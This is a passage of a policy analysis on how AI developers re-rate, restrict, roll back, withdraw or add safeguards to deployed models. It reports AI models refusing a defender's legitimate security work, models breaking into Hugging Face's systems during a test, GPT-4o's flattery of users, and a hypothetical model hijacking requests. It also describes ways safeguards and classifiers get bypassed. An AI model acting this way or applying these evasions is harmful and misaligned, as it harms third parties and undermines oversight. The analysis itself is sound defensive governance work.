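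For the invented model, the indicator could be the best score that any public agent program achieves on the 80 tasks. When that score reaches 38.8%, the claim about 35% fails. The developer can then identify the decisions that relied on that claim, such as the choice of light safeguards, and reopen them without rewriting the whole case.

AI developers would have a harder time finding good indicators. An aircraft produces measurements every time it taxis, but people who misuse a model try to hide it, and serious misuse may be rare. A year with no known serious misuse is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do. Most of the evidence would have to come from deliberate tests, which someone has to keep funding after the model's launch.

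*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that companies build safety cases into their frontier safety policies, so that a change in either can prompt a review of the other. For example, a company might shorten its testing interval when a claim in a safety case lapses, or recheck an old safety case when it revises a threshold. When the proposal appeared in January 2025, no frontier AI company had published a safety case.

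### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI changed its assessment of the model Astra within a month. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

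On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and expert judgment. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted without being sure that Astra had reached the level, as the developer in the invented example has to once its claim lapses.

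By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it announced this in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model that the company had placed at that level. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

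Expert-led tests on real software provided more direct evidence. OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Without this check, OpenAI would have based part of its rating on a browser that was easier to attack than the public release.

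The outside results were less clear-cut. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models' hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still gave Astra the Critical rating. This seems right, because a failure in one set-up doesn't disprove a success that OpenAI reproduced in another. But outsiders can't easily check the decisive tests, since OpenAI withheld the product names and technical details to protect systems that might still be vulnerable.

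OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. The new rating came before release, so it meant some delay and extra safeguards for the company. Raising the rating of a model already in use could also mean taking abilities away from paying customers.

### Whether OpenAI revisited Sol's rating

GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test case for that situation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated the model High for hacking but not Critical. An important reason was an internal test called VulnLMP, in which Sol spent days looking for flaws in well-protected, widely used software. It found promising leads but did not turn any of them into a complete working attack.

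On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Some critics thought the models had met the Critical definition. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought a plain reading of the definition covered them. Johnson also saw room for dispute, because the definition requires attacks "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether these qualified. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical.

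The incident is weaker evidence about Sol than about the unreleased model, because Sol might not have been able to do alone what the two models did together. OpenAI later found that the unreleased model was the primary driver, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had also reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. This matters little for a capability assessment, which is supposed to measure a model without its safeguards. But it means the incident provides little evidence about the protections around the public version, which OpenAI believes would have prevented the break-in.

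Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the incident shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate by much, because benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that the best models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards disabled. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20% chance that Sol's rating was too low, and that such an incident was 60% likely if the rating was right and 90% likely if it was too low. The incident would then raise the 20% to only about 27%. That increase would be a good reason to test Sol again but not enough to change its rating.

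Epoch AI's argument doesn't show that the July rating was correct, though. If the earlier results pointed to an ability that meets the Critical definition, OpenAI rated Sol too low from the start.

OpenAI did return to the question, at least formally. On 28 July it promised to take its findings to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. On 6 August it released an updated Sol in ChatGPT and rated it below Critical because its measured abilities were similar to those of the July version, which it had also rated below Critical. Any mistake in the July rating would therefore carry over to the August one. The next day, in its announcement about Astra, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed Sol as High.

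The results that OpenAI published with Astra in September offer some new evidence about Sol:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 34 of 226 (15.0%) |
| CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks | 28% average success | About 27% average success |
| VulnLMP | No complete working attack | Retired |

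Sol's higher score on FrontierCyber may mean that Irregular got more out of the model, but the number of challenges also changed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Its score on the long attacks hardly changed. Sol also did far worse than Astra on the same tests, which supports a lower rating, although a model weaker than Astra could still be above the threshold. A second run of VulnLMP would have been the most useful comparison, because that test had helped keep Sol's rating below Critical, but OpenAI replaced it with newer benchmarks and expert-led tests. A developer that retires a test should keep it working while any model whose rating depends on it is still in service.

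No developer seems to have publicly raised a model's capability rating after release. The correction in Anthropic's August Risk Report comes close, but it concerned missing classifiers, not an underestimated ability. This may be because companies replace their models every few months and focus on rating the successor. Developers may also have incentives not to raise a rating. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so raising Sol's rating would have been expensive and embarrassing.

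OpenAI could still check Sol's rating fairly easily. It could give Sol the same browser and operating system it gave Astra, with the same tools and at least the 41 hours Astra had for the browser, and add the result to Sol's system card.

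## Restricting who can use a deployed model and for what

If OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rating, it could block some users or uses without withdrawing the model from everyone, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse any request.

### The deployment-corrections toolkit

O'Brien and colleagues call such measures deployment corrections and sort them into five groups:

- **User restrictions:** banning particular people or groups, or admitting only approved ones.
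- **Frequency limits:** capping the number of prompts, users, calls to other software, or applications built on the model.
- **Capability restrictions:** filtering outputs, ending customers' fine-tuning, or shortening the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once.
- **Use restrictions:** forbidding high-stakes applications, or limiting tools such as web browsing.
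- **Shutdown:** anything from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine these. It might let outside auditors fine-tune the model, for example, while other customers can only send it prompts.

Their response process has four stages. In preparation, the developer writes a response plan, agrees on backup systems with customers for whom an outage would be dangerous, and puts its right to restrict the model into their contracts. In monitoring, it collects logs, test results and outside reports, and separates real incidents from false alarms. Execution includes containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which fixes the cause. If someone is using the model to design a pathogen, the developer can contain the problem by disabling the account, but fixing the model may take much longer. Most access controls are a form of containment, so they mainly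 limit harm while the developer works on a fix. In recovery, the developer tests the fix, restores service and works out why its earlier checks missed the danger.

In one of their invented cases, an ordinary business decision causes the problem. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts because customers ask for it. Agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run continuously, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for several months, exempting only pre-approved customers in areas like emergency services.

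That company could reverse its own decision. In the water company example, the developer would have no setting to change back, so it would need a control that happens to interfere with the hobbyist's program.

In another of their cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team understands the problem, and its leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. The company's response plan had given the leader that authority.

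### Controls on users

An account ban is the simplest control. It needs logs that connect harmful requests to an account, and a person or automated system to review them. Google (2026) describes using automated systems, human reviewers and log data to look for misuse of its consumer products. Once staff have identified an account, they can disable it in minutes, but a patient attacker can spread requests out so that no burst triggers an alarm. A banned user can also open a new account. If the offender uses another company's app, the developer may see only the app's account, and disabling that would cut off all the app's users.

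Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. They take effect slowly unless the developer has already verified its users. Until then, it must either leave unverified users connected or lock out legitimate customers. The checks also don't stop someone using a stolen account. O'Brien and colleagues describe a company that considers keeping its model open to approved customers during an attack, but shuts it down for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

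Customer tiers attach a set of permissions to an account or project. Setting them up takes time, because someone has to vet the applicants, but the developer can then move a model to a stricter tier by changing a setting. Tiers don't stop an approved customer from misusing the model or passing access on to others. They also have to work wherever the developer sells the model. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers other companies' models, uses separate model names for OpenAI's security tiers, for example. If a cloud partner runs the model on its own servers, the developer needs a contract that sets how quickly the partner must apply a new restriction.

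Regional limits usually rely on the user's internet address. They can take effect almost immediately, and OpenAI had blocked users in Italy by the time O'Brien and colleagues wrote. People can get around them by routing their traffic through another country. An internet address also doesn't reveal nationality, which became a problem in June 2026 during the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

### Controls on what the model does

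Rate limits need little preparation beyond a count of each account's requests. How much they help depends on how often the model succeeds. If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, and an attacker makes n independent attempts from each of a accounts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(an)

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, cutting the daily limit per account from 100 attempts to 5 lowers a single-account attacker's chance of succeeding at least once that day from 63% to 5%. But the hobbyist's program broke in on 9 of 20 attempts, or 45%, and at that rate five attempts still give a 95% chance of success. An attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts a day under the new limit, so rate limits work much better when new accounts are hard to get.

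A cap on tokens per task could help more against a capable agent, since the models McFadyen and colleagues tested on hacking kept doing better when given more tokens. But an attacker could get around the cap by saving the model's notes and continuing in a new session, and the cap would also stop legitimate long tasks.

The developer can quickly switch off its own web browser or code-running tool, but customers can still connect the model to their own tools. A hobbyist's program can get a command from the model, run it on the hobbyist's computer and send back the output, so removing the developer's tools wouldn't stop the water company attack. Ending fine-tuning works better, because in a closed deployment the customised versions are also on the developer's servers. The developer has to refuse new fine-tuning jobs and find the existing versions that pose the same danger. Finding those versions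 requires a record of what customers trained and on what data.

To block a subject area, such as writing attack software, the developer needs a classifier that can recognise it. If one is already running, the block can take effect within hours, but it will miss requests that users disguise or split into harmless-looking parts, and it will stop some legitimate work. If the developer sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, a student with an innocent question still gets an answer. The weaker model must still be available, and the developer should test it with the same new agent program first, because it may have underestimated that model too.

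### Astra and Argon at launch

In 2026, OpenAI and Google both used customer tiers to release models with strong hacking abilities. They set these limits at launch, so the releases don't show how customers would react to losing an ability they already had.

OpenAI's programme began in February as Trusted Access for Cyber. By June, it had three tiers: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defensive work, and a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, the technology news site The Stack reported two new tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red also allows authorised attacks, for example when a company hires specialists to break into its own network.

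OpenAI announced limits on Astra on 1 September. It planned to give access for advanced security work to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue customers later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the testers included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme, though OpenAI wouldn't name the companies. Other customers could use Astra with its ordinary safeguards. Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

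In late November, eleven weeks after Astra's release, Daybreak Blue customers were still waiting. OpenAI's guide to the programme listed these permissions:

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

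OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* (5 November) introduced a specialised model of the same name for finding and fixing software flaws. Even approved customers must turn on Daybreak for their requests, and they may not resell access or build the model into products for their own customers.

Google opened its latest model much faster. On 30 September it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google gave vetted defenders a version without safeguards against hacking, Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Google said it was still adjusting the public version's safeguards with help from early testers. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses and consumers could use the model.

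The defenders were members of the Fairwind Program, which Google had launched on 2 September. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct before admitting it. Members may give access only to their internal security teams, and must use individual logins that resist phishing and track what those employees do. Members can't share or sell access.

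Argon's public release came 13 days after the limited one, a short head start for a hospital that has to find a flaw, test a repair and install it on machines in constant use. The defenders also kept a version with fewer restrictions, which may matter more than the head start.

### Tightening the same controls later

Once a developer has tiers, it can use them to restrict a model already in service. If OpenAI decided that Sol was as dangerous as Astra, it could give Sol the permissions that the table lists for Astra. Daybreak Blue customers would go back to standard safeguards, while Daybreak Red customers would keep their access.

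That wouldn't be enough if the standard safeguards were too weak. Tiers let trusted customers avoid some refusals, but an attacker with an ordinary account can get whatever the standard safeguards fail to block. The developer would also have to strengthen those safeguards, limit long agent runs, or require more users to verify their identity. It could also treat more accounts as higher risk, but it would then refuse more innocent requests.

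OpenAI introduced a new requirement for individuals already in Daybreak, who had to register a physical security key by 1 October 2026 or lose their access. A physical key is much harder to steal remotely than a password, so the rule reduces the danger from hijacked accounts. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI also applies standard safeguards to API requests that don't specify a tier, whereas earlier models defaulted to the customer's highest tier.

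A deadline suits a gradual change like the security keys, but a newly discovered ability may not leave time for one. While it tests better safeguards, the developer could temporarily cap agent runs by unverified accounts and send hacking requests to a weaker model. Verified defenders could keep their access unless evidence suggested attackers were using their accounts. The developer would relax the cap after testing the new safeguards against the program that caused the problem.

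### What companies promise in the meantime

Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to use interim measures if a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. These measures had to give the same level of assurance as the safeguards but be faster or simpler to put in place. Examples included blocking responses, switching to a less capable model in one subject area, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the measures, and had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the measures weren't enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold.

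This promise was useful because it specified the fallback. Its weakness was the standard of "the same level of assurance", which is hard to check quickly. A company that needs months to test its permanent safeguards can't easily show in two days that a temporary block works as well. The policy called for prompt action but set no deadline in days. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. The framework is less specific about which customers would lose access while the company decides.

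O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more concrete rule for biological weapons. If there is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. A framework could apply a similar rule after a failed capability assessment, without waiting for evidence of misuse.

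### The cost to defenders and small users

Restrictions can stop people from using models to prevent attacks. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, but Anthropic's models refused, Forlini reports. Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model instead.

Small organisations may also find it harder to get approval. When Google announced an earlier security model in July, it reserved access for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that most organisations couldn't use the model and that Google hadn't published its selection criteria.

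Google DeepMind (2026) defended limited access by arguing that governments and trusted partners could use the July model to find and fix serious flaws before attackers exploited them. People outside the programme can benefit too, because everyone who uses a repaired product is safer. Google says that Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Zorz points out that Google didn't say whether anyone had fixed it.

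The programmes have grown quickly. Fairwind had over 650 partners at its launch, according to ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026), an automated news summary. In October Google was adding hundreds more, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). OpenAI started its programme with $10 million in grants for using its API, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber, Gates Its Most Capable Security Model* (2026), an AI-written article. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to admit more customers.

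These figures partly resolve the objection. A few hundred well-chosen partners could protect a great many people if they include the makers of widely used software. Those partners would do less for a small company with an unusual system. That company can apply to OpenAI, but paying doesn't guarantee approval, and an independent researcher can't apply directly for Daybreak Red. Fairwind applicants have to go through a Google Cloud account team. Neither company's description of its programme gives the share of applicants accepted or the usual wait.

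Vetting delays matter most during an attack, when a company that has just discovered intruders can't wait days for a background check. Developers could vet hospitals, utilities and small security firms in advance, offer them emergency access that expires after a few days, and log its use in detail. They would still have to confirm that the person asking for help was the defender and not the intruder.

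## Withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version

When restrictions can't make a deployed model safe enough, its developer can replace it with an earlier version or withdraw it without a replacement. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version within days of an update that had made the model too flattering. Replacing a model because it is too capable is harder.

### How developers swap one model for another

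Customers' software requests a model by name. A developer can switch some names to new weights, so that every customer using the name gets the new model at their next request. Other names always refer to the same weights, and customers who use one have "pinned" their version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives an example of each from GPT-4o. In March 2025, "chatgpt-4o-latest" referred to the updated version then running in ChatGPT, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" referred to a fixed version from November 2024.

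Pinning to a specific version protects businesses from unexpected changes, but it complicates a safety withdrawal. If the developer only moves the general name to a safer model, customers who pinned the dangerous version keep using it. The developer must also close the pinned name. It can reject requests to that name, which makes customers' software fail, or redirect those requests to another model, which keeps the software running but may change its results without anyone noticing.

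Developers often switch users over in stages, so that a fault in the new arrangement affects few people at first. The old model stays in service until the last stage, so a developer that fears misuse should move unverified accounts first and trusted customers last. A conversation can continue across the switch because the app sends the earlier messages with each new one, and a different model can read them. Wu notes that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might change models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

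Agents in the middle of long tasks are harder to switch to an earlier model. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, stopping it leaves the records split between two systems, and a weaker model that takes over may misunderstand the plan. The developer could let running tasks finish, but that would also let attackers finish theirs. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack in OpenAI's tests, so a 24-hour grace period would be long enough for an attacker who had started five hours before it began. It seems safer to let each agent complete its current step, save its notes and stop.

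Some copies may run on servers that the developer doesn't control. A cloud partner that holds the weights, or a customer with a copy on its own premises, has to shut that copy down itself. A reseller that only passes requests on loses access as soon as the developer stops answering them. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to keep a record of who has access to a model, how, and on whose servers. Without this record, a developer couldn't be sure that a withdrawal was complete.

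When developers retire a model for ordinary reasons, they often keep it available to some users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business customers can also turn on some older models for a limited period, under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. To withdraw a model for safety reasons, OpenAI would have to end both kinds of access too.

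### OpenAI's rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After an update that month, it began to praise almost any idea a user put forward. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI set out what had happened in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

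| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began returning users to the previous version |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its detailed account |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, so OpenAI could change it without changing the weights. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the old version back and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Some users therefore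 had the faulty version for about five days, although the new system prompt reduced the problem after three.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of its ability and behaviour, safety tests, and hands-on trials by expert staff. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

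OpenAI said early on that several changes, each of which had seemed like an improvement, had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that won approval through flattery.

OpenAI noticed the fault from users' feedback and its own monitoring in the two days after the full release. It then began adding a sycophancy test to its release process and decided that behavioural faults, such as deception, could block a release even without precise measurements. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and it planned an optional early-testing phase for users. These changes should make a similar failure less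 likely, but none would speed up the next rollback.

### Why a dangerous ability is harder to roll back

Returning to the previous version of GPT-4o worked in April 2025 because that version didn't have the fault, which was one of behaviour rather than excess capability. In the water company example, the developer hasn't changed the model since its release, so there is no update to undo. The developer's previous model may also be able to break into the network with the hobbyist's program, in which case only switching to a weaker model would work.

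The developer can run the new program on each model to find out which are weak enough. Suppose the current model breaks in on 9 of 20 attempts, the previous one on 7, and the one before that on none. Returning to the previous model would achieve little. Even the oldest model isn't certain to be safe, because 0 successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 16% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval).

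O'Brien and colleagues allow for this problem by suggesting that a developer also withdraw earlier versions if it doesn't know whether going back would help. In their hypothetical case of a model that hijacks other users' requests, the company offers no earlier model until it has checked whether those models could do the same. It also asks other developers to deny internet access to any existing model trained with more than 70% of the computation used for the dangerous one. That limit looks too high, because a model just below it could catch up with a gain equivalent to multiplying its training computation by only about 1.4, and most of the elicitation techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed gave gains equivalent to multiplying it by more than five.

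An older model may also refuse fewer dangerous requests. Forlini reports that in one hacking evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI replaced Astra with Sol, attackers would have a less capable model that refused fewer of their requests, so OpenAI might need to add stronger classifiers to Sol first.

A new system prompt would be less useful as a stopgap, too. It can reduce flattery because most users aren't trying to defeat the prompt, but an attacker would try. The developer might also take much longer to notice the problem. Anyone can recognise flattery, but few users ask for help with an attack, and those who get it have good reason to keep quiet.

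### Anthropic's promise to remove a model

Under its 2024 and 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that if it couldn't protect a model, it would replace it with one below the capability threshold and restore the original once the required safeguards were in place. If the danger was theft, it promised to delete the weights. It expected to need these steps rarely. The replacement rule was well suited to cases where a model proved more capable than assessed, because it required a weaker model, not just an older one.

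The 2026 versions no longer include this promise. Version 3.1 contains no commitment to remove a model that Anthropic can't protect, and none of the changes Anthropic has logged since then, up to version 3.4, restores one. The current policy does include promises to delay development and deployment, but only for models capable enough to automate AI research. Those promises apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that it has contained the risk. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

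Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against a long pause in development, but a weaker one against withdrawing a single model for a few weeks, since the company could continue its research and sell an older model in the meantime. Some customers would probably still leave for a competitor whose model might be no safer.

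### What a withdrawal costs

Early withdrawals were fairly easy because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, not many other products depended on the models yet. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Shutting down a widely used model could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. It could also breach the developer's contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend writing exceptions for emergencies into those contracts and agreeing on refunds in advance.

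User protests can also lead a company to bring a model back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that many users protested and some cancelled their subscriptions. VentureBeat reported that within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying customers and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

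*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Complaints about losing the choice of model often came with demands for users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they suggest that a small group can be very vocal, but they are a poor guide to how ChatGPT's users felt in general.

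*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. The return of GPT-4o gives this warning some support, although OpenAI had removed the model for commercial reasons and might have refused to restore it if it had posed a serious danger.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). If ChatGPT still had the 500 million users it had in April 2025, that would be half a million people. A developer might have no time to give notice if it has to withdraw a model urgently for safety reasons or because a government orders it to, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Promises of notice like Altman's need an exception for such cases.

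Withdrawing a model would also take it away from defenders, including approved security teams that might have kept access under tighter restrictions, while attackers could switch to open-weight models.

These drawbacks may affect which models a company is willing to shut down. Forlini reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved but kept Sol in service. The unreleased model was more capable and had been the main driver of the attack, so the difference in danger could also explain the decision.

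### What withdrawal leaves behind

A developer can switch off only the copies of a model that it or its partners control. Withdrawal does nothing to stolen copies of the weights, or to copies of weights that the developer has published. Anthropic's old promise to delete weights it couldn't secure would have helped only if it deleted them before a theft.

People also keep whatever the model has already produced for them, such as an attack program or a list of software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has widely circulated a design for a pathogen. The developer can stop the model from producing more designs but can't contain that one. It can still search its logs for similar requests and warn the people at risk, such as the makers of software in which the model found flaws. The developer should therefore keep the logs even if it deletes the model.

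Other developers may have trained their own models on the model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Those models can acquire some of the original's abilities, and they keep working after it is withdrawn. In 2024, Anthropic dropped protection against distillation from the lower of its two security standards, reasoning that the models it covered had not reached dangerous capability thresholds. If a later test showed that one of them had, other developers might already have trained several models on its outputs.

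### Rehearsed shutdowns and fallback models

A developer can reduce some of these problems by practising. O'Brien and colleagues propose training staff for the most likely and most severe emergencies, and for unforeseen behaviour. They ask developers to consider how widely to share the power to start a shutdown, but don't recommend who should have it. One of their examples is Toyota, where any production-line worker can stop the line by pulling a cord. Restoring the model should be much harder than shutting it down, and ideally outside experts would test it first.

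In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to run exercises for several emergencies, including severe jailbreaks that might require it to restrict access. The governance commitments in the current version don't mention these exercises, although the company may still run them.

O'Brien and colleagues want customers whose safety depends on a model to have a backup, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. They warn that some customers will build inadequate backups. For the most dangerous uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start.

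A developer could rehearse switching to the fallback model by sending it 1% of traffic for an hour, then 10%, and checking whether customers' software still worked. The drill should include cloud partners, to find out how long they take to act. The developer also needs enough servers to run the fallback for everyone, and has to re-test it whenever elicitation improves. This limits how much testing a company can avoid by retiring old models, because at least one weak model has to stay ready for use.

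O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share the revenue lost from withdrawing a dangerous model, much as shipowners insure one another through mutual clubs. The members would need to agree on minimum standards for pre-release testing, or careful companies would be paying for the mistakes of careless ones.

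## Strengthening the safeguards of a model in use

A developer can also keep a model in service and make its dangerous ability harder to use. In the water company example, the model would still be able to break into the network, but the developer would try to stop customers from using it to do so. Most users would notice little difference. Developers who have published a model's weights can't rely on most of these protections, because users can run the model without them.

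### Layers of protection

A developer can retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. The training data also needs similar but harmless requests paired with helpful answers, or the model will start refusing those too. These two aims can conflict. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but the share of the most serious biology requests that it handled safely fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Retraining also produces a new version of the model, which can have side effects, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025.

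A developer can add separate classifiers without changing the model itself. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who disguised both the request and the answer so that neither looked harmful by itself. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. For Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

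When a classifier blocks a request, the system can route it to a weaker model. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, along with requests that its hacking classifiers had flagged. This is safe only if Anthropic hasn't underestimated Opus 4.8's capabilities as well.

Developers also check stored conversations. These checks come too late to block an answer, but they can use a larger, slower monitoring system because no user is waiting for the result. They can find bypasses that the live classifiers missed and patterns spread over many conversations. To make these checks possible, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability for 30 days, including traffic through its cloud partners.

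These layers can fail together. Constantin explains that the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers occurred on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging for about 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic searched the raw transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Updating a classifier

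An update often starts with a report that harmful requests are getting through. The report may come from an outside researcher, the developer's own monitoring, or government testers, who found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after release. The developer reproduces the bypass and looks for the cause. If the developer's rules cover the request but the classifier missed it, the classifier needs more examples. If the rules don't cover the request, someone has to rewrite them.

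Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company turns a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, into training data for the classifier. The rules divide uses into prohibited ones, permissible ones that come close to being prohibited, and clearly harmless ones, and a language model generates example conversations of each kind. After someone bypasses the classifier, a language model also writes many variations on the reported attack, so that the new classifier can recognise more than one wording.

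The developer then sets a threshold, and the classifier blocks any exchange that scores above it. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This kept the nuisance to ordinary users constant, so they could compare how well different classifiers resisted attacks.

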